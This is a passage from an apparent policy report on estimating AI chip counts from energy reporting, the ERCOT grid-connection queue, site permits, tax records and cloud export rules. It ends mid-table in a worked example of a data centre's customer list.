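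Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report each year to a European database, except those used only for defence or civil protection. They report their total energy use and the energy use of their computing equipment, and dividing the first by the second gives PUE. The Commission's summary of the first round put the average PUE a little under 1.4. Many operators had not reported, so the total from that round understates data centre energy use in Europe. Totals for each country and for the Union are public, but figures for individual sites are confidential.

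Operators also report a measure of their servers' computing capacity, but it reflects AI compute poorly because it comes from efficiency tests designed for ordinary processors. A server with eight accelerators can do dozens of times as much AI arithmetic as its central processors alone, and the tests capture little of this difference. Adding a field for the number and model of accelerators to the existing reporting system would fix this.

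Germany's version covers smaller sites and makes more of the data public. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 applies from 300 kW of connected load, enough for about 200 H100s. Operators must publish their figures and send them to a federal register, with exceptions for trade secrets. If a site reports properly, an analyst can find its annual electricity use and PUE, and needs outside evidence only for the AI share, the load and the type of chip. As passed in 2023, the act also requires data centres opening from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 or less, so 1.2 is a sensible default for a new German site that has not yet reported. The usual figure for Germany as a whole, about 20 TWh in 2024, is an estimate by Borderstep, a private research institute, rather than a total from the register.

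### How the Berkeley laboratory got 176 TWh

Most discussions of American data centres cite an estimate that they used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's total. It comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, which the Department of Energy announced in *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024). Although a government department published the figure, it comes from a model rather than a measurement, and some of the model's most important inputs are private.

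The laboratory worked from equipment to electricity:

1. It took annual server shipments, largely from commercial market research, and estimated how many servers of each type went to the United States.
2. It assumed how long servers last, to turn shipments into an installed stock.
3. It multiplied the stock by the average power of each type of server, with separate figures for servers with accelerators.
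4. It added storage and network equipment.
5. It multiplied the result by a PUE for each kind of data centre.

This is the formula at the start of the section in reverse. An analyst who takes the 176 TWh, applies Berkeley's AI share and converts the result back into chips will get roughly the number of chips that Berkeley put in. The result mostly repeats private shipment estimates, though it may look like official confirmation of them. Any mistake in the shipment data would carry through unchanged.

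The figure is still useful in other ways. Analysts can borrow the model's assumptions about load and PUE, which are documented and reasonable. The figure also excludes cryptocurrency mining, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so it is a cleaner starting point than commercial electricity sales. Once EIA has a metered total, analysts can test the model against it. If EIA found 20% less electricity use than the model predicted for the same year, either the country had fewer servers than the market researchers thought, or the servers were running at lower loads than the model assumed.

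No later edition seems to have replaced the 2023 figure. The Congressional Research Service was still using it in May 2026, and Edwards in November. The report that gave the 2023 figure also projected that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of American electricity by 2028. The high end is nearly twice the low end, largely because no one knew how many accelerators companies would buy. An analyst could estimate the 2026 share by interpolating between the 2023 figure and this range, but the result would be a forecast from 2024, with no information about what companies have installed since.

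### On-site generation

Utility meters record only the electricity a site buys, and AI companies increasingly generate some of their own because they can't get a big enough grid connection soon enough. Suppose the example site's gas turbines supply 300,000 of its 700,000 MWh. Its utility would report sales of 400,000 MWh, and the formula would give 39,000 H100s instead of 68,000. A site running entirely on its own turbines would appear to have no chips because it would have no utility sales. Irish metered consumption has the same gap, since some data centres there run on gas.

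The correction is simple if the data exist:

site's electricity use = grid purchases + on-site generation − electricity sold to others

EIA collects data on generation and fuel use from American power plants with at least 1 MW of capacity, including many owned by factories and other businesses. These surveys cover plants connected to the grid, so they can miss turbines that serve only a data centre. Environmental permits list such turbines, but they give the maximum the turbines may run, not how much they actually ran. EIA asks about energy sources in its pilot surveys. If it also does so on Form EIA-872, that form would be the first regular national source to cover both a site's electricity purchases and its own generation.

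Counting the whole output of a power plant next to a data centre can make the site look far too large, because some of these plants also sell to the grid. An analyst should check whether the plant's output is more than the building could use.

### Shared buildings

In a colocation building, one meter may cover dozens of tenants, only a few of whom do AI. The landlord knows how much power each has rented, and it is tempting to use that as the AI share. Suppose an AI company rents 60% of a building's capacity and uses 80% of what it rents, while the other tenants use 40% of theirs:

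AI share = (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

Using 0.6 would undercount the chips by a fifth. Other tenants often rent more power than they need, so the error will usually be an undercount. Many landlords meter each tenant separately for billing, and those readings would solve the problem, but they rarely appear in government records.

Searching electricity records by company name can miss the data center space a company rents. An AI developer that rents halls from ten landlords may not appear in any electricity record, and a search for its sites would find only the campuses it runs itself.

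A national survey faces this overlap too. The landlord knows the building's total electricity use and its PUE, while the tenant knows what the servers are. If EIA asks only the landlord, it may learn little about accelerators. If it asks both, and the landlord reports the whole building while the tenant reports its own hall, EIA will count the hall's electricity twice unless the form identifies the building.

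## Reading grid connection requests, utility filings and site permits

Electricity meters show only data centres that are already running. Developers request grid connections, buy land and apply for permits long before a data centre opens, so the records of these steps can show where accelerators will go years before anyone installs them. But developers also request power they will never use, and the records describe buildings and megawatts rather than chips.

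### One data centre's paper trail

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data centre in Texas. Local utilities own the wires, and ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs the grid for most of the state. The project leaves roughly these documents:

| Step | Main documents | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | An information form; perhaps an option to buy land | The utility; county records may show the land deal |
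| Connection request | Location, megawatts and planned start date | The utility and ERCOT; the public sees totals |
| Study | Engineering studies and a computer model of how the site will behave on the grid | The utility and ERCOT |
| Deposit | Letter of credit or bank transfer; proof of control over the site | The utility; ERCOT on request |
| Signed agreement | Connection agreement; contract with the company that will use the site | The parties and ERCOT; sometimes the public, in redacted form |
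| Construction | Building registration, air permits, tax exemption | Mostly public, often under an unfamiliar company name |
| Energisation | ERCOT's approval to draw power, then meter readings | The utility and ERCOT; the public sees totals |

The order varies, and a developer may well apply for an air permit before signing anything with the utility.

ERCOT treats data on individual projects as private, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but it has released some county-level figures to that newspaper and the *Houston Chronicle*. Otherwise, outsiders rely on slide presentations. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* extracts the totals from 30 of these presentations, going back to September 2022.

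Officials can see much more. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections, and ERCOT (2026) listed the evidence it might request, including purchase orders, delivery schedules, construction contracts and bank statements. For counting accelerators, the most useful document is probably the contract with the company that will use the site, because a contract with an AI company is much better evidence of what will go inside than the developer's name. Developers could previously meet several of these requirements by signing a declaration, so ERCOT may see the contracts themselves for the first time during the audit.

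ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December 2026. Projects that fail the checks or don't respond will lose their place in the current round of studies.

### What ERCOT's totals contain

In June, ERCOT (2026) said that large electricity users had asked for more than 438 GW, and that nearly 90% of the requests came from data centres. This total is obviously not a forecast. The most power the Texas grid has ever delivered at once is 85.5 GW, and if developers built all the data centres and filled them with B200s, Texas would have about 164 million of those chips, with some 25 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by early 2026.

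The best public breakdown by stage is from April, when ERCOT (2026) reported a total of 445.8 GW by 2033:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72.0% |
| Studies under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 4.9% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |

*ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, from New Project Media, reports that more than 300 GW of the requests still had no studies in June and that ERCOT often has only minimal information about these projects. According to The Texas Tribune, a project can enter the queue with little more than an information form. ERCOT also moves power that it has studied but declined to approve back into the "no studies" category, so some projects in that category have already been studied.

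The 5.9 GW at the other end of the table isn't what the sites were using in April. It adds up the highest demand that ERCOT has ever recorded at each one. ERCOT also publishes a monthly figure, which adds up each site's highest demand in that month. In ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) the monthly figure is 3,883 MW, against 9,042 MW approved to energise. The slide dates both numbers to March 2025, but the presentation is from March 2026 and the year is evidently a misprint. Comparing this with ERCOT's presentations for other months gives a short series:

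| Month | Approved to energise (MW) | Observed monthly peak (MW) | Observed as a share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 7,502 | 3,960 | 53% |
| March 2026 | 9,042 | 3,883 | 43% |
| June 2026 | 8,926 | 3,966 | 44% |

The first row comes from ERCOT (2025) and the last from ERCOT (2026). Approvals rose by 19% between November and June, while the observed load grew by 6 MW. An analyst who treated approvals as a sign of new computing power would have reported rapid growth in a period when large sites used almost no additional electricity.

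The most likely reason is that sites fill up slowly. In August, 17 projects lacked only ERCOT's final approval, and ERCOT lists their demand as 6,608 MW "over 5 years", so approvals can cover power that a site won't need until the early 2030s. Cryptocurrency mines also complicate the comparison. They were a large part of the first wave of requests in Texas, and they often switch off when electricity is expensive, so a fall in mining could hide a rise in AI power use. ERCOT could separate the two because it records each project's type.

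Sites below 75 MW are missing from all these figures. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data centres and cryptocurrency sites between 25 and 75 MW, totalling about 8,766 MW. That is nearly as much as all the large loads it had approved. The average site, at 56 MW, could hold more than 30,000 H100s.

Growth in the queue also depends on when ERCOT processes the requests it receives. The total jumped by 172 GW in March, according to lli-radar, mostly because ERCOT added 137 recently received requests for about 140 GW. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) traces the surge to one utility, Oncor. The jump is therefore not good evidence that demand for AI changed suddenly in March.

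### Discounting the queue by stage

A better estimate gives each stage its own chance of completion:

expected peak demand = requested power × chance that the site opens × share of the requested power it uses

ERCOT doesn't publish the share of projects at each stage that eventually open. The chances below are invented to show how the method works with the April figures:

| Stage | Requested (GW) | Low chance | High chance | Result (GW) |
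|---|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 1% | 10% | 3.2–32.1 |
| Under review | 93.7 | 10% | 30% | 9.4–28.1 |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 40% | 70% | 8.8–15.4 |
| Approved, not operating | 3.2 | 80% | 95% | 2.6–3.0 |
| Observed energised | 5.9 | 100% | 100% | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 | | | 30–85 |

The next step is to allow for sites that open but use less power than they requested. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT counted data centres at 49.8% of their requested power, based on what earlier ones had used. Applying that percentage to everything except the 5.9 GW already observed lowers the range to about 18 to 45 GW.

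More than half the width of the 30–85 GW range comes from projects with no studies, which ERCOT knows least about. A request for 1,000 MW with no study, no land and no customer adds 10 to 100 MW to the estimate, and there are hundreds of these requests. A forecast for the next two years can reasonably leave them out, because they probably can't finish their studies and get connected in time. They matter for a 2033 forecast, but that forecast is mostly a guess about the AI industry.

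A single discount for the whole queue is misleading when most of the requests are new. lli-radar calculates that the observed load is 0.9% of the power requested. Applying that rate to the April total would give about 4 GW, which would mean no growth by 2033. Latitude Media reports that the queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. The observed load was 1.8% of the queue that November and 0.9% in March. The share halved because ERCOT added new requests to the queue, not because projects became half as likely to succeed.

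Comparing today's sites with an older queue makes more sense, because a large site takes years to open. In September 2022 the queue was 38.1 GW. The load observed in March 2026 was about 10% of that, and approvals were about 24%. These aren't true completion rates, since some of the approved projects may have joined the queue later. Applying the 24% to the whole April queue would give 106 GW, far above the state's record demand. Most of today's requests are for sites at a much earlier stage, and requests have been cheap enough to file that many of the sites probably have no customer.

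An analyst needs to know when each request entered the queue, when it reached each stage, and whether it shrank or disappeared. ERCOT must already have most of this information. It could publish yearly completion rates by stage and project type without revealing any company's plans, and analysts would no longer have to guess those rates.

### Speculative and duplicate requests

A speculative request comes from a developer who hopes to find a customer later. A site with approved power is valuable, so a developer can profit by getting in line first and selling or leasing the site afterwards. A duplicate request comes from a company that wants one data centre and asks for power in several places. Latitude Media reports that industry experts suspect large AI companies of doing this.

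Duplicate and speculative requests affect an estimate differently. Suppose a company needs 500 MW at one site but files a request for that amount in each of four Texas counties, adding 2,000 MW to the queue. An analyst who gives each request a 25% chance gets the right state total of 500 MW, but assigns 125 MW to every county when one will get 500 MW and the others nothing. If the company also filed a request in Ohio, the Texas total is wrong too. Speculative requests, by contrast, may not lead to a data centre anywhere.

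Some duplicate requests are filed under different names. An AI company looking for 500 MW may talk to four developers, and each may file a request in the hope of winning the contract. Matching applicants' names wouldn't find these duplicates, but matching the intended customers might, if the developers have named them.

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, addresses both problems. It covers new loads above 75 MW and requires a study fee of at least $100,000, proof of site control and disclosure of "substantially similar" requests, according to Mondaq. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) describes the detailed rules that the state's utility commission proposed in March. Developers would have to post security of $50,000 per MW, which would become a non-refundable fee once they signed a connection agreement.

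At $50,000 per megawatt, the deposit for the 300 MW site is $15 million. That is a lot for a speculator who holds only an option on the land. But the site could hold about 125,000 B200s, worth around $5 billion at $40,000 each, so the deposit is only 0.3% of what an AI company would spend on hardware. Such a company could file four extra requests, lose all $60 million in deposits, and still consider it a cheap way to avoid a year's delay. Deposits should therefore deter speculators more effectively than they deter duplicate requests from rich companies, which is why the duty to disclose matters.

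Developers can also prove site control cheaply. ERCOT accepts an option agreement, under which the developer has paid only for the right to buy the land. Under the disclosure rule, Texas can't easily check whether a company left out a request in another state.

### Batch studies

ERCOT used to study requests one at a time. Each new project nearby could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, forcing their developers to start again. In June 2026 the Texas commission approved a new system in which ERCOT studies eligible projects in groups, the first of which is called Batch Zero.

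Some of its projects count as base load, which means that ERCOT preserves the capacity they gained through earlier studies. Others will receive whatever the grid can support, which may be less than they asked for. In August a second *ERCOT Update* (2026) from Vegas gave the preliminary results as of 28 July:

| Preliminary status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
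| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for an allocation | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no computer model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The base-load projects average about 430 MW, and those waiting for an allocation average about 900 MW. A completion rate based on the older, smaller projects may not apply to the newer ones, which need more money, equipment and transmission lines.

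The table contains 688 projects totalling 498 GW. The Texas Tribune reported in August that ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects totalling over 474 GW, and other news outlets have used similar numbers. The project counts may differ because ERCOT counts the phases of a project separately in one place and together in another. Someone may also have confused this queue with the one for power plants, which had 1,949 requests totalling 463 GW in June. An analyst should use the megawatts and not calculate an average project size from the news reports.

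Batch Zero should eventually produce a list of committed projects, which will be a sounder basis for forecasts than the old queue or any other list ERCOT has now. In spring 2027, ERCOT plans to tell each project how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. Developers must then post security and prove site control by a deadline planned for June. ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026) describes this step as a commitment gate, after which ERCOT updates the transmission plan using only the projects that pass.

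Even then, the allocation may not equal the size of the site. The new rules let customers connect sooner if they build their own power plants or allow ERCOT to reduce their electricity use when the local grid is short of capacity.

For the next few months, ERCOT's most useful list is the one for its quarterly stability studies, which projects must go through before they can start. In August, ERCOT expected six large loads totalling about 1,959 MW to start in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 totalling 6,874 MW in the second. If they all drew that much power by summer, they would more than triple the load observed in June. Observed load has been flat since November, which suggests that they will take much longer.

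### Do the remedies work?

The clearest result comes from Ohio, where state regulators approved a new tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. Large new data centres must now pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. Once developers had to make this financial commitment, AEP Ohio's data centre requests fell by over half, from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW.

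It isn't clear how much of the missing 17 GW was speculative. Some of the developers behind it may have moved to a utility with easier terms, which would make Ohio's queue more accurate but another state's less accurate. The drop also doesn't prove that developers will build the remaining 13 GW.

Texas has so far produced less evidence of which projects are serious. The Batch Zero rules excluded 294 GW, but those projects can apply again, and the 205 GW or so that qualified is still 2.4 times the state's record demand. ERCOT also reviewed 290 of the developers' computer models and found only about 18% acceptable the first time. A bad model suggests that the developer is unprepared, but a serious company could also submit one if it hired a careless engineer. The December audit and the 2027 commitment deadline will be stronger tests, because developers will have to produce contracts and money.

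A signed grid connection agreement is useful evidence that a project will be built only if withdrawing would be expensive. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem reported that contracted demand waiting for a connection grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, nearly three times the country's peak use. About 140 data centre projects accounted for around 50 GW. These customers had signed connection contracts, which would put them at an advanced stage in the Texas table, but Ofgem worried that many were speculative and in February 2026 asked for views on tougher financial requirements.

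Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that similar measures are spreading across the United States, although state politics and the way utilities make their profits are complicating them. Regulated utilities earn a return on the equipment they build, so they have some reason to believe an optimistic developer.

### Forecasts, contracts and rate cases

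Utilities and grid operators also publish forecasts of future demand, which can look more authoritative than a queue even when they are based on the same requests. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, including more than 250,000 MW from large loads. ERCOT itself says the forecast is wrong. Citing both the queue and the forecast as evidence of AI growth would count the same requests twice.

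From 2027, a Texas rule will exclude large loads from the forecast unless they have signed connection agreements that meet the new standards. The total could fall sharply even if no company cancels a data centre, so the analyst should then start a new series, as with export licences.

PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Virginia to Illinois, starts with a statistical forecast of demand and adds load adjustments. A utility requests an adjustment when it expects big new customers that the statistical forecast would miss, and PJM reviews the evidence. The statistical forecast already includes some data centres, so the adjustment does not show their total demand. If a utility expects data centres to need 5 GW and the statistical forecast includes 2 GW of that, the adjustment should be 3 GW, because adding the full 5 GW would count 2 GW twice.

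Contracts and legal disputes sometimes identify a single site. When a data centre needs a new power plant, the utility may have to ask a state commission for permission and explain who the plant is for. Entergy Louisiana, for example, proposed three gas plants with a total capacity of 2,262 MW, mainly to serve a Meta data centre. Their capacity gives a rough idea of the site's size, although plants need spare capacity and may also serve other customers.

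Utility Dive reported that a dispute in Texas over a data centre next to a wind farm revealed the names of the developer, Crusoe, and the customer that plans to run the site, Ensign. Neither name would appear in ERCOT's public totals. Rate cases, in which commissions decide what utilities can charge, can produce similar evidence because other parties ask about the forecasts. The utility's written answers are often more informative than its original application.

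Another Texas proposal would define a "large computational load" as a site where computing equipment makes up at least half of electricity demand, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. The records would then distinguish data centres from factories, but not AI sites from cryptocurrency mines.

### Federal decisions in 2026

The United States has no national version of ERCOT's queue. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, had mostly left the connection of large customers to others. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. The orders do not cover ERCOT because FERC has little authority over the Texas grid.

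In its order to PJM, FERC found that PJM's rules may not deal adequately with how large customers apply and how PJM studies them, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). The Trump administration had suggested one set of national rules, including uniform study deposits and penalties for withdrawing (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC instead let each region answer separately, and Linklaters gives 17 August as the deadline for replies.

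Letting each region set its own stages and deposits may speed up connections, but it makes the records harder to combine. If one region counts a project when it applies and another when it pays a deposit, the total of their queues has no clear meaning. National definitions of the stages would have helped analysts even if the deposits differed.

A national register could come from grid reliability rules. In July FERC told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets technical standards for the grid, to develop criteria by the end of the year for registering data centres (Marshall and Tamborrino, 2026, *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*). 商傳媒 reported in December that FERC had also approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry. The report linked the requirement to PJM, so the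 registry may cover only that region.

Such a registry would be valuable because it would list existing customers, whereas a queue mainly lists projects that may never be built. It could also reveal duplicates if every entry included an address and the name of the ultimate customer. It wouldn't show what kind of computing the customer does, and a developer could stay off it by building two separately connected 40 MW sites, unless the rules counted them together.

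### Air, building and tax files

Once construction is close, local and state files become more useful than the grid connection queue. Many of these files are public, and each describes one physical site.

Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and the generators need air permits. The permit documents usually give the number and size of the generators. Suppose a permit lists 100 generators of 3 MW each, including 20 spares. The other 80 can supply 240 MW, which at a PUE of 1.2 leaves 200 MW for computing equipment, enough for about 100,000 B200s.

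Estimating the number of chips at a site from its backup generator permits works best when the operator wants backup power for the whole building. A company that trains AI models can save its progress and restart after a power cut, so it may buy generators for only part of the site, which would make the estimate too low. A permit can also cover later phases that the company hasn't started, which would make the estimate too high. In Texas, some generators qualify for simpler permits that require no public notice, so an analyst has to search the environmental regulator's database to find them.

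Permits for gas turbines have to be read differently, because turbines may supply a site's everyday power. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a data centre in Abilene plans to get up to 1,200 MW from the grid, on-site gas and batteries combined. The air permit for its gas plant covers about 360 MW. An estimate based on the permit alone would miss most of the site's power, and adding the 360 MW to the 1,200 MW would count the turbines twice.

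The best-known attempt to estimate a site's power from turbines and permits concerns xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In January 2025 the company applied to the county health department for a permit covering 15 turbines. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and used the turbines' models to estimate a total capacity of 421 MW. The city's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed heat coming from 33. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW.

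Someone with only the permit would therefore have missed about 40% of the generating capacity visible in the April photographs. The permit still gives a fairly good estimate of the number of chips. Its 247 MW, plus the 150 MW the site was approved to draw from the grid, comes to 397 MW. At 1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, that could power about 236,000 H100s, and xAI said at the time that it had about 200,000 GPUs. Using the larger turbine count would have given a much higher estimate, because some of those turbines were temporary and a site needs spares. The agreement is partly luck, since capacity figures don't measure the electricity the chips used.

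A series of building registrations can show when each hall of a data center should be ready, and that limits which generation of chips could go in first. In Texas, large construction projects usually have to register with the state's licensing department under its disability access rules. The register can also show a site's owner, location and estimated cost. The cost often covers only the building, so dividing it by a price per accelerator wouldn't give a reliable chip count. Floor area is also a poor guide to computing capacity, because a rack of Blackwell GPUs uses many times as much power as a rack of ordinary servers.

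Texas also exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25% sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, electricity and much else. The state comptroller has named 147 qualifying projects, many of them under the names of shell companies. The amounts are confidential, which is a pity, because they could support a direct estimate. Suppose one site saved $100 million in a year. Its exempt purchases would be:

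$100 million ÷ 0.0625 = $1.6 billion

If AI servers made up 70% of that amount and cost $40,000 per accelerator, the site bought about 28,000 accelerators. The comptroller's staff could make a more accurate estimate if they have the invoices. Invoices to a Texas data centre would also cover chips made in the United States, which customs entries do not.

The same site can have one name in the land records, another on the tax list and a third on the air permit, so matching records by address or parcel number is safer than matching them by company name. Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* describes lists of data centres with air permits, tax exemptions and local development agreements. A site that appears on all three is much more likely to be real than one that appears only on a developer's website.

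Even a careful search leaves large gaps. The Texas Tribune bought data from two private companies and found 582 existing and planned data centres in the state, but the data included power estimates for fewer than half of the new projects. In a later version, The Texas Tribune (2026) warned that the list may contain duplicates and is still probably an undercount. Adding up only the known power figures would underestimate the total, but assuming that the other sites are the same size would probably overestimate it, since companies like to announce their biggest projects.

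## Using cloud providers' customer records

Permits and tax files can help locate a data centre, but they don't identify the companies that rent computing power inside it. Those customers may use it remotely, even from another country. The best evidence of who they are is usually in the cloud provider's customer records, which governments have only begun to request.

### Why other records miss the user

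Suppose a Singapore company owns 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents 3,000 of them to a software firm in Jakarta whose parent company is in Shenzhen. Engineers in Shenzhen log in and train a model. Malaysian customs records the chips' arrival and the local utility records the electricity, but neither has information about the Jakarta firm or its Shenzhen parent. The 3,000 chips still count towards Malaysia's installed stock, but an estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies should include them too.

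Export licence files long left out computing power rented through the cloud. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing such computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips without a licence even when buying them required one.

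Cloud providers know more about what a customer uses than about who the customer is, because they have to bill for usage. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch 2024), Tim Fist points out that billing data already include the hardware a customer rents and the chip-hours it uses (a chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). Companies told the Commerce Department that they collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Those details are not enough to find out who owns the customer.

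### The January 2024 proposal

Know-your-customer records are the files a provider keeps to establish who its customers are and who owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies keep such records. It covered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. The main duties were:

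| Duty | What the provider would collect | What the Commerce Department would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Names, addresses, payment sources, emails, phone numbers and internet addresses; proof of identity for foreign customers | A description of the procedures and a yearly certification |
| Report large training runs | The foreign customer's identity and details of the run | A report on each run |
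| Supervise foreign resellers | Evidence that resellers check their own customers | Resellers' procedures on request, and their reports of training runs |

The customer list would have stayed with the provider, which would have had to keep each record for two years after the account was closed or last used. The yearly certification would have included how often the provider failed to verify a foreign customer, but not who its customers were or how many chips they rented. Even with the rule in force, the department couldn't have calculated China's share of American cloud computing from the providers' routine filings.

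The training reports would have been more useful. Fist notes that providers would have had 15 days to file one, with the amount of computing and the expected start and end dates. From these an analyst can estimate the number of chips:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

If a report described a run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, the customer would need about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, or about 39,000 at 30%. 10²⁶ operations was the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The reports would have covered only foreign customers, and only models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal left the exact technical threshold for later.

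The proposal would also have required providers to identify the beneficial owners of any customer that was a company, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. If five people each own 20%, none of them meets the ownership test, so the provider has to judge who is in control. This definition also wouldn't reliably identify Chinese companies. A Shenzhen company with thousands of small shareholders may have no 25% owner, while a Chinese citizen living in Paris could own 30% of an otherwise French company.

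The proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their customers, and American providers would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that didn't. DWT, a law firm, notes that the government could not have directly enforced the checks on foreign resellers and would have relied on American companies to police their business partners. The proposal's definition of a US provider also excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries, so accounts held with a subsidiary might have escaped the rules unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

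The proposal never became a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025. The training reports and reseller checks came from Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The customer identification duty came from an order Trump himself had signed in 2021. BIS's November 2026 rule changes the export regulations and doesn't finalize the 2024 proposal.

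### What governments hold today

In most countries, cloud customer records remain with the companies that created them. Investigators can demand a suspect's records, but a government without a reporting rule has little data from which to calculate total use. It may know less than the cloud providers do about who uses the chips on its territory.

The United States obtains some customer information through export licences. The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, requires a list of remote users and makes the company receiving the chips screen out unauthorised users. Licences for some Middle Eastern countries also carry reporting requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

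BIS guidance from May 2025 gave exporters a reason to collect more information. It listed warning signs, including a cloud company that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China and a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips. An exporter that follows the guidance may therefore have records of a foreign site's electrical capacity as well as its customers, but BIS won't necessarily have copies.

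### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's interim final rule of 19 November 2026 added a licence requirement for suppliers sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre. They need a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Know" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement just by not asking.

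Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the total for all the chips involved. For H100s this works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |

This is a low threshold. At $35,000 to $50,000 each, 760 H100s cost $27 million to $38 million, and they need only about 1 MW of power. BIS's 2025 guidance had recommended extra scrutiny for data centres above 10 MW. The 100-day training run described above would need nearly 40 times as many H100s.

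The law firms' summaries don't make clear whether BIS will add up the computing power rented to different customers. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies", and Wiley to power for "an entity". If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, it exceeds the threshold only if BIS counts both. How BIS counts could greatly change the number of licence files.

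Operators must add up computing power across data centres that work as a single system by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data. Two sites that each provide 500 H100s to a Chinese customer would be below the threshold separately, at about 7.9 million TPP each, but above it together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. This would make the customers' chips easier to count, but it could also keep some of them below the threshold.

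Data centres that were providing customers with this much computing power before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. These applications may be the most useful part of the rule for measurement because they should describe chips already in use, unlike most of the new licence files for Malaysia and four other countries.

The rule will bring BIS at least three kinds of record:

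- suppliers' applications to send chips to data centres that will serve these customers
- applications from data centre owners or operators that already serve them, or start to do so later
- reports on chips going to American-headquartered companies in the five countries, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Much of that evidence will probably stay in company files unless BIS asks for it. The monthly reports won't necessarily show who rents the chips.

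Adding up the licences would still understate how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or social media videos, and these can need a lot of accelerators. It also doesn't cover chips in the United States, because renting them out there isn't an export. Some operators may end a service instead of applying for a licence. Others may worry about drawing attention to past business, since the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments.

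No official figure exists to check the total against. BIS announced the rule without estimating how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Turning customer files into an estimate

Suppose the Malaysian data centre gives an analyst its full customer list:

| Customer | Billing address | Ultimate parent's headquarters | H100s reserved | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Indonesia | China | 3,000 | 2,400 |
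| Reseller | Singapore | Singapore | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Research laboratory | Malaysia | Malaysia | 2,000 | 800 |
| Not rented | – | – | 1,000 | 0 |

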